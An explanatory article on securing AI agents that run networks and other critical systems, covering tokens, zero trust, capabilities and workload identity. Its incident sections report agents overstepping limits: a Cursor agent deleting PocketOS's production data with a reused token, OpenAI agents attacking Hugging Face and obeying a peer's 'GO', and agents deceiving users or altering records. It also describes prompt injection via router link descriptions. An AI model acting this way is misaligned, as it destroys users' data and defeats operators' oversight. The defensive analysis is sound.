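# Access control, authentication and integrity for AI agents on networks and other critical systems

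## What these agents do and which protections they need

Access control limits who may use a system and what they may do there. It depends on authentication, which verifies the requester's identity, and on integrity protection, which detects unauthorised changes to commands and records. Engineers developed these methods for people and conventional software. Organisations now also apply them to AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools with limited human involvement. These agents diagnose faults, change settings and run commands on cloud networks, telecom networks and other systems whose failure affects many people.

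### The agent loop

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST], 2026) describes an agent as at least one generative AI model and the software that equips it with tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

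An event such as a message, an alarm or a scheduled job starts the loop. The software around the model, called the runtime, assembles a list of text containing the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, relevant memory and the new request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given parameters. If it returns a tool call, the runtime executes the function, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the number of rounds reaches a fixed maximum.

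For example, an agent might work for the operator of a large network. An alarm reports packet loss between two sites, meaning that some packets, the small units of data that make up network traffic, never arrive. The agent calls a tool that lists the routers on the path, and then a tool that reads each router's error counters. On one router, the counters show thousands of damaged packets on link A and none on link B. Routers send traffic along the path with the lowest total "cost", a number that engineers assign to each link, so the agent requests a change to that router's configuration that would raise the cost of link A from 10 to 1,000. If the change goes through, traffic moves to link B, and the agent reads the counters again to confirm that the loss has stopped.

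The model in this loop only produces text, which other software must act on, so the operator can place a check between the request and the router. Pirch and colleagues compare this to an operating system, whose core treats users as untrusted and checks their requests before accessing a file or device. The loop also has a built-in weakness, because the tools' output goes into the same list as the operator's instructions. All four widely used agents that Pirch and colleagues studied mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

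### Authentication, authorisation and integrity

When the request about link A arrives, the operator's systems must check three things. Authentication establishes whether the caller is really the network-operations agent or an intruder's script. Authorisation determines whether this agent may change this setting on this router now. Integrity means that the command reaching the router is exactly the one that the agent sent and the operator allowed, and the log of what happened needs the same protection afterwards. A request can pass one check and fail another. For example, if someone changes "A" to "B" in a properly authorised command on its way to the router, the router will push its traffic onto the faulty link.

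Most of these protections rely on a few cryptographic tools. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives an unrelated one. A secure hash function also makes it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. A system can therefore store the hash of an approved router command and recompute it just before running the command to check for alterations. This check fails if someone can replace both the command and the stored hash.

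*Digital signatures* close that gap. They use a pair of linked keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives to anyone who needs it. To sign a message *m*, the agent's software computes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to get a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). The receiver computes H(*m*) from the message that arrived and runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which accepts only if the signature matches both the message and the key. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one or forge a signature without the private key. A server can also use signatures to authenticate a caller by sending it a fresh random number to sign, since only a holder of the private key can return a valid result. The server learns whose public key it has from a *certificate*, in which a trusted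 authority signs a statement that a given key belongs to a given name.

A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signer may still be a thief with a copy of the key, and the command may not be sensible. An attacker can also record a signed command and resend it later, so designers include a timestamp or a single-use number in the signed text.

An *access token* is a credential that a program presents with its requests in place of a password. A server issues the token after authenticating the program. The token typically names the program, the service that should accept it, the permitted operations and an expiry time, and the server signs it so that the holder cannot change those terms. OAuth is the common standard for issuing tokens. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher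 and colleagues, 2026), it is also the primary method of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A stricter design requires the caller to prove that it also holds a secret key (proof of possession), so that a stolen token alone is useless. Exposed tokens remain a problem, and in September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

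### Least privilege and zero trust

Security engineers use the word *principal* for any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. *Least privilege* is the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its current task needs. While the router agent is investigating, it only needs to read counters. When it proposes the change, it only needs to write one setting on one router. The rule limits damage whatever the cause, so it is unusually valuable for a program whose failures are hard to foresee, but it is also harder to apply to such a program. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will need to do. An agent with too few permissions stalls partway through its investigation, and the obvious remedy is to grant it more than any one task requires.

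Least privilege is central to *zero trust*, which Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out for NIST in *Zero Trust Architecture*. Older networks concentrated their defences at the edge. Once past the firewall, a user had broad access, and so did an attacker, who could move from one machine to the next. Under zero trust, defenders assume that an attacker is already inside. A connection is not trusted just because it comes from the company's own network, and access to one resource does not give access to another. Each decision also depends partly on current conditions, such as the state of the caller's machine, the time and the caller's recent behaviour. Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area is then trusted. The aim of zero trust is to make that trusted area as small as possible by moving the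 checkpoint close to each resource.

The checkpoint has two parts. A *policy decision point* allows or denies a request, and a *policy enforcement point* carries out the decision. In the router example, the enforcement point is a gateway in front of the router. The gateway holds the agent's request and queries the decision point, which decides based on the operator's rules, the agent's identity and the current circumstances. The gateway then passes the command on or drops it. This division lets one set of rules govern many gateways and keeps the rules out of the agent's software. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, call checks inside the agent's process the most common approach and structurally the weakest, since a fault in that process can disable the agent's restraints along with everything else.

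Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an administrator's mistake in the rules can open or close access across a whole organisation, and that an outage of the decision point can halt its work. A thief with valid credentials can still do whatever the account may do. They also grant access per session and accept a check made "sometime recently". That is a loose standard for an agent, which may make dozens of different tool calls in one session. Oswal and Cadeddu's system instead consults the policy before every action. Writing in 2020 about AI agents that manage network security, Rose and colleagues called the way such agents authenticate "an open issue" and warned that attackers might trick or impersonate them.

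### Why agents fit neither kind of account

Organisations usually issue user accounts to people, whom they have trained and can hold responsible, and service accounts to programs, whose code reviewers can read and test before it runs. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, draw the same distinction, basing trust in a person on authentication and training and trust in a service on code review. Neither basis works for an agent. Reading the router agent's code shows which tools it could call, but not which it will call in a given case. The same alarm may lead to different actions on different days because the model's output involves random sampling, the surrounding text differs or the vendor has updated the model. Text that the agent reads while working can also mislead it.

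If an agent uses an engineer's account, every log will record the agent's changes as the engineer's, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out. A service account avoids that confusion but usually has fixed permissions. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives two examples: Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, ties roles to service accounts at deployment, and developers register OAuth permissions when they set up an application. Both practices rely on someone knowing in advance what the program will do.

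Oswal and Cadeddu go further and argue that agents differ from services in kind, partly because an agent may exist for only one task and because anyone who can call a model over the internet can create one. Both work for a company that builds controls for agents, and they offer design reasoning but no measured results. They concede that workload identity, which the infrastructure issues to a running program, suits agents fairly well, but it lacks a way to decide what a caller that chooses its own actions may do. The new difficulty is therefore mostly in authorisation. Much of the difficulty with identity is old, and NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* presents early agent deployments as a return of identity problems that computer systems have had for decades.

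Some vendors have responded by creating a third kind of account for agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent an identity separate from those of users and services and logs its actions under that identity. Each agent identity must have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions about its lifecycle.

### Four sources of harm

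Suppose the router sends all its traffic over the failing link. An outsider could have caused this by stealing the agent's token and sending the command directly, without involving the AI model. Short-lived tokens and proof of possession make a stolen token less useful, and least privilege limits what the thief can reach.

An attacker can also cause the same command through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in an agent's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, routers let engineers attach a free-text description to each link. Someone able to edit that field could write that link B is about to shut down and that all traffic must move to link A. The agent reads the description along with the counters and complies. Authentication succeeds here because the command comes from the genuine agent, and any signature on it is valid. The defence therefore has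 to come from rules about the action itself or limits on what such text can influence. NIST's notice also lists poisoned training data and deliberately planted backdoors, through which an attacker corrupts the model before the agent starts work. These attacks look much the same at the router, which receives commands that serve the attacker but come from the genuine agent.

An agent can make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. The model may confuse two routers with similar names, or take last month's errors for today's because nobody reset the counter. Ordinary automation makes mistakes too, but it tends to repeat them under the same conditions, so testing finds many of them. An agent can handle a case correctly in ten tests and then get the same case wrong in production.

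An agent may also knowingly exceed its task. For example, after the decision point refuses the change, the agent might find an engineer's password in an old configuration file and log in with it to finish the job. "Knowingly" here means only that the agent's input stated the limit and the agent acted against it. In its notice, NIST recognises the risk that models may pursue misaligned objectives even when nobody has tampered with them. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies formally defined such events. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

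That definition does not depend on intent, so it covers serious blunders as well as deliberate overreach. This is practical because both can leave identical commands in a log. The difference still matters to designers, because a reminder to check the router's name may prevent a mistake, but an agent looking for a way around a refusal will be stopped only by controls that do not depend on its cooperation, such as storing the engineer's password where the agent cannot read it.

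### The six-agency guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 six government agencies from five countries published joint advice on adopting agents. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it together with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, takes its initials from the Australian centre that heads the list of authors. It sorts the risks into five categories:

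- *Privilege risks*: agents hold more access than they need, or attackers steal keys and tokens that organisations have left unchanged for long periods, shared among several agents or protected poorly.
- *Design and configuration risks*: the set-up is unsafe from the start, for example because the system checks permissions once at start-up and relies on that answer from then on.
- *Behaviour risks*: the agent acts in ways its developers did not expect. An agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Prompt injection and deception by the agent belong here too.
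- *Structural risks*: agents, tools and outside components depend on one another, so an error or a compromise in one of them spreads.
- *Accountability risks*: investigators cannot reconstruct why something happened, because decisions pass through several agents, logs are long and repetitive, and identical prompts can lead to different actions.

These categories describe weaknesses in a system, regardless of who or what exploits them. For example, excess privilege increases the damage from a thief, an injected instruction, a mistake or a disobedient agent. The guidance illustrates the categories with invented scenarios and gives no figures on how often each occurs, so it offers little help in ranking them.

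The agencies' main advice is that organisations should treat agents as part of ordinary cyber security, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

Actual use has already gone beyond this. The guidance opens by acknowledging that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Malik and colleagues describe agents working on a cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres. Microsoft also offers telecom operators a framework for network-operations agents, and a post on its site, *Evolving the Network Operations Agent Framework* (rickliev, 2026), refers to customer deployments over the preceding year.

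The router change hardly seems low-risk. Malik and colleagues warn that one misconfigured network device can set off a regional outage affecting millions of people. On a strict reading of the guidance, the agent could diagnose the fault and recommend a remedy, but something else would have to make the change. Yet the guidance also recommends human approval before agents carry out high-impact actions, advice that would be unnecessary if the agencies expected everyone to keep to low-risk tasks. Even the diagnosis may not be low-risk. Rose and colleagues say organisations should protect network diagrams and configuration files because they help attackers choose targets, and an agent tracing packet loss has to read much the same information.

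## How an agent's privileges are misused

An agent's privileges can cause harm even when every access control works as configured. In most of the cases below, the caller presented a valid credential and the rules allowed the action. Either someone had granted too much access, or the system lacked a check, such as one to confirm that the person making a request had the right to make it. Engineers knew about some of these weaknesses decades before AI agents existed.

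### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The software architect Norm Hardy explained the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the company's engineers let it write to any file in the directory. It also wrote debugging information to whatever file the user named. One user named the file in SYSX that held the billing records. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the records.

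Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused to write to any file in SYSX, it would turn away users with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file, programmers would have to update it whenever someone added another sensitive file. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company for the statistics and the user for the debugging output, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs then turned out to need more than two authorities, including some unrelated to files.

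Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use that resource. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A user who has no capability for the billing records cannot pass one on, so the trick fails without the compiler having to check names. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

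Agents often end up in the compiler's position because organisations give them strong permissions and let many people send them requests. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has write access to every file on the company's devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Similarly, an employee who is allowed to report network faults but not to change routers might ask the network-operations agent to raise the cost of link A. The gateway confirms that the agent is allowed to change that setting and passes the command on, but nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to change it.

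Capabilities would help here, but less reliably than at Tymshare, where programmers had fixed in the compiler's code which authority went with which output. In an agent, the model chooses which authority to use, and prompt injection can alter that choice. An agent that holds capabilities from five people could still use one person's to serve another. Capabilities work best if the surrounding software gives the agent only those that belong to the current requester and task.

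### Privilege creep

*Privilege creep* is the gradual build-up of permissions beyond what a program's work requires. Suppose the network-operations agent starts with read-only access. During an outage, an engineer gives it write access to the routers in one region so it can help. A few months later, another team extends that access to a second region and to the firewalls for a migration. Each addition had a good reason, but nobody removed any of them, so a year later the agent can cause an outage almost anywhere on the network by mistaking one router's name for another.

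An agent can also have too much access from the start. ASD's ACSC mentions a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In one hypothetical scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all that access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments.

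Agents have misused their privileges without an attacker being involved. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where users build software by describing what they want, deleted data from a customer's production (live) database while working in development. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the customer a rollback would not work, and that the customer then recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company introduced automatic separation between development and production databases. Without that separation, an agent with permission to work in development could also change production data.

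Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, recounts a similar loss in March 2026. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online learning site DataTalks.Club, was building a new website on infrastructure shared with DataTalks.Club's course platform. He let a coding agent run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources. The agent mistakenly created duplicate resources and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the course platform's production database. Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. Grigorev then added deletion protection, more backups and daily tests of restoring them, none of which changed the agent. He concluded that he should not have delegated the command that destroys resources along with the commands that plan and build them.

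### PocketOS and the reused token

An agent can also exceed its intended access by finding a credential created for another purpose. This happened at PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for bookings and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the day after it happened, on 25 April 2026.

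The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's cloud provider, Railway, although nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. It was a bearer token, so Railway accepted it from the agent just as it would have from Crane. A single request deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's production data, in nine seconds.

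Crane and Railway disagree about why a token for domain names could delete a database. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project and environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for third-party applications. PocketOS could therefore have created a token that worked only in staging, but probably not an ordinary token that could only change domains.

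Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, during which users could cancel them, but the agent used an older API that deleted volumes immediately and without confirmation. The backups also seemed to disappear. Crane blamed Railway for storing a volume's backups inside the volume. Abdelwahab said that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite.

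The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This output, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's later explanation of a choice need not match what produced the choice. It does confirm that the instructions were in the agent's input and did not prevent the deletion.

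Published accounts of the recovery conflict. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote in his post that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He said PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and he had spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered and credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring it within 30 minutes. Cooper gave the same figure. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), says the data was restored "apparently in full".

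Other accounts describe a worse outcome for PocketOS. IANS reports in *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) that restoration took more than three days and left significant gaps. Chandler writes that the database was restored from the three-month-old backup, but in the same article quotes Railway as saying it had restored the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

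The first-hand accounts are consistent if their figures measure different things. PocketOS lacked its recent data from Friday afternoon until Sunday, or about two days. The problem had lasted roughly 30 hours when Crane posted, and the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper dealt with it directly. Those 30 minutes cannot be counted from the first contact, because Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer believed someone else was already working on the ticket. The reports of lasting gaps in the data seem to be based on Crane's Saturday post without his Sunday update. Crane and Cooper had opposite reasons to slant the story but agree that the data came back, so a full or nearly full recovery is the best-supported version.

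Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and to the backups. The delay makes such a mistake reversible but does not limit what a stray token can do.

### Old permission, new circumstances

Permission can also go out of date while an agent is working. Suppose that at 9:00 the policy decision point allows the network-operations agent to move traffic from link A to link B. The agent gathers evidence for the next 20 minutes. At 9:10 engineers begin maintenance that cuts link B to a tenth of its normal capacity, and the operator's rules forbid moving traffic onto a link in that state. At 9:20 the agent sends its command. The gateway would block the command if it checked permission again, but if it relies on the stored decision from 9:00, it passes the command on and link B is overloaded.

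Attackers can exploit the same gap. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without reviewing its privileges, and the system decides at start-up what the agent may do. An attacker takes over the component and uses the stored decisions to reach sensitive account functions that should have required a new check for each request. Because the agent is poorly separated from other agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

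Stored decisions also weaken an operator's response to an attack. If an administrator notices something odd and withdraws the agent's access, the agent may still be able to use it until the session ends. Checking every call avoids this, but each call must then wait for the decision point. A compromise is to store each decision briefly. If decisions expire after one minute, a withdrawn permission works for at most another minute.

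### Trust between agents

Organisations often divide a job among several agents. One might diagnose packet loss, a second draft the router command and a third apply it. Giving only the third agent write access to routers, in line with least privilege, is not enough to protect them if each agent acts on whatever the previous one sends. Anyone who can mislead the first agent can then change a router. Authentication between the agents does not prevent this, because it lets the third agent verify that the message came from the second, but not that someone with the right to order the change did so.

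Errors can spread the same way. ASD's ACSC describes planning, retrieval and execution agents that keep handing one another vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which later agents accept as true.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tests failed to isolate the machines from the internet and the agents from one another. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanging messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials and ran code on 41 of the company's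 production servers, as Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and service credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models.

OpenAI describes a case in which one agent wrongly trusted another. The first agent had paused after reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Some other agents that read the same messages refused to take part, so the outcome depended on how each agent responded. The agents were being tested without many of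 the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI later found that, in one such test, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of its public chatbot, ChatGPT.

### Impersonation with stolen keys

Monitoring software may miss the use of a stolen key if the thief's requests resemble the agent's usual traffic. METR (2026) describes the theft of one of its keys in March 2026. A researcher had put a dashboard for running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page. A flaw made the login check "fail open", meaning the fault switched the check off instead of keeping everyone out. An outsider found the page and got an agent to reveal the key it used to call an AI company's models. Over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the AI company had given METR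 for free. The extra use did not stand out because METR's own tests use so many credits, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the thief reached no sensitive information.

Theft from a supplier can affect far more organisations, because the supplier may hold tokens from hundreds of customers. Businesses put Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, on their websites and gave it OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. The Record's *Salesloft* reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the customers' tokens. Google's investigators knew of at least 700 victims.

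Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the theft. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential on 12 August, explored the system over the next two days, and returned on 16 August to count the support cases. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. Salesloft cut off Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned it was a victim on 23 August, six days after the theft.

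The tokens gave the intruder whatever access each customer had granted to Drift, without needing an employee's password. The stolen data also contained further credentials, because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, judge that harvesting credentials was the intruder's main aim, and saw the intruder search the stolen data for cloud keys and passwords. According to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*, a later attack through applications from another supplier, Gainsight, grew out of the same theft and may have affected more than 200 further Salesforce accounts.

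Limits on the tokens contained some of the damage. The intruder also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, but Larsen and colleagues state that those tokens could not access any other account at the same companies. At Cloudflare, the intruder reached the support cases but none of the company's services or infrastructure.

### What METR's catalogue counts

These cases show that each kind of misuse is possible or plausible, but not how common it is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, one attempt at a systematic list, contained 44 incidents by June 2026 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of these, the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope and also used some deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring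 or erased evidence from its logs. The list predates the July attack, in which some models tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of models that AI companies had shared with it. It found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent, keeping every incident with enough detail. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two incidents anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

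The 44 incidents therefore cannot be read as a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period, and the list favours striking cases. Anthropic's large share reflects what it chose to publish and does not show that its models misbehave more often than others. METR collected the incidents for an assessment of four AI companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any of the companies could have withdrawn silently and that they could redact information about themselves. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

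The total also depends heavily on the definition. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. METR's list covers only deliberate overreach, not mistakes or thefts by outsiders, and it doesn't show which of the routes in this section deserves attention first.

### Matching protections to routes

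The table lists the missing check for each route and the protection that supplies it. Delayed deletion and separate backups also limit the harm from a destructive command, whichever route it takes, but not the harm from data theft.

| Route | Missing check | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | May the requester do this, as well as the agent? | Delegation that keeps the requester on record and limits the agent to what both may do |
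| Privilege creep | Does the current task need this permission? | Least privilege, with just-in-time access that the system grants when needed and withdraws soon after |
| Credential reused for another purpose | Does this token's purpose cover this operation? | Tokens limited to one operation and environment, stored where the agent cannot read them |
| Old "allow" decision | Is the permission still valid now? | A policy decision before each action, or stored answers that expire quickly |
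| Trust between agents | Did someone with the right to order this action do so? | Delegation that the receiving system can trace to its source, with a separate policy check on the final action |
| Stolen key | Is the caller the program that received this key? | Proof of possession, short-lived tokens, and alerts and limits on unusual use |

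## Proving which agent is calling, and protecting its credentials

The quickest way to give an agent access is to reuse a credential that somebody already has. NIST's August post describes three common versions, in which people tell an agent their password, run it under their own user account on a laptop, or give it a long-lived API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with every request. Any of these gets the agent working within minutes, but makes it harder to find out later who did what.

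Suppose the cost of link A changed from 10 to 1,000 at 02:14 and nobody remembers ordering it. If the network-operations agent shares an engineer's password, an administrator cannot tell from the router's log which of the two made the change. NIST says that sharing credentials undermines *non-repudiation*, which means having evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it. Financial transactions and the sharing of health records depend on such evidence. If several agents share one password, an administrator also cannot block one without blocking the rest.

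An agent running under the engineer's account on a laptop causes the same confusion. It can also do everything the engineer can, including reading any keys in the engineer's files. NIST adds that local agents are hard to keep in a central register, so after an incident the organisation may be unable to show that an agent was running.

A long-lived API key may belong to a single program, but it works for anyone who holds it. If the key leaks, the operator cannot tell the thief's requests from the agent's by the key alone, and nobody knows how many copies exist. According to NIST, people often leave keys unencrypted in configuration files and logs, and a key usually gives access to a whole service instead of only the few functions the agent uses.

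These habits seem widespread. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

### How a starting program gets an identity

A program usually needs one credential to authenticate before it can obtain another, so engineers often paste a password into a configuration file. Workload identity removes the need for that first password because the infrastructure examines the program from outside and confirms its identity.

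The best-known framework for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list both among the standards that NIST may use in its project on agent identity. For the router agent, SPIRE would work as follows:

1. An engineer writes a rule on the SPIRE server. Under this rule, a process gets the name "netops-agent" if it runs on the operations machines, under a particular system account, and from a container image (a packaged program with the files it needs) that has a particular hash.
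2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. It can do this with a document that the cloud provider has signed, or with a key inside the machine's security chip.
3. The router agent starts and contacts the helper over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It sends no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end and which account it runs under, and asks the container software which image it came from.
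4. If the answers match the rule, the helper gives the process a private key and a certificate, signed by the server, that contains the name "netops-agent". SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default, and the helper replaces them before they expire.

No engineer handles the private key, and a copy of it stops being useful soon after the certificate expires. SPIFFE also allows the identity document to be a signed bearer token, for connections where certificates are impractical.

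The certificate is only as reliable as the rule behind it, because anyone who can start a program that fits the rule gets a genuine identity. This matters more for agents than for most services, because many agents have a tool that runs commands on their own machine. If those commands run in the same container and under the same account as the agent, they fit the rule too. A prompt injection that led the agent to download and run a script could give the script a valid certificate for "netops-agent". The operator can prevent this by running the model's commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no connection to the helper.

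### Mutual TLS

With mutual TLS, the agent can now use its certificate to authenticate to the gateway in front of the router. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, only the server normally presents a certificate, and the user logs in afterwards. In mutual TLS, both the gateway and the agent present one.

The agent and the gateway first agree on a shared secret. In the classic method, both sides know a large prime number *p* and another number *g*. The agent picks a random number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*<sup>*a*</sup> by *p*. The gateway picks a random number *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own random number, so both arrive at the same secret, *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*. An eavesdropper who has seen only the two messages cannot feasibly compute it.

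Neither side has yet verified the other's identity. The gateway sends its certificate and a signature over a hash of all the messages exchanged so far. The agent checks that the SPIRE server signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired and contains the gateway's name, and that the gateway's signature matches the key in the certificate. Then the agent sends its own certificate and signature, and the gateway makes the same checks. An attacker cannot reuse signatures recorded from an earlier connection, because the random numbers in the messages are different each time.

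Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret and add a check value to everything they send. If someone changes "A" to "B" in the router command in transit, the check fails and the gateway rejects the message. This protection applies only between the two programs that hold the keys. Many companies put a load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers, in front of their services. If the load balancer ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, the gateway authenticates only the load balancer and has to rely on it to identify the original caller.

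### One name for many copies

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four meanings of an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent as configured with its instructions and tools, the particular running process, and the authority delegated to it. Each can change while the others stay the same. For example, an attacker can alter an agent's instructions through prompt injection without changing the model.

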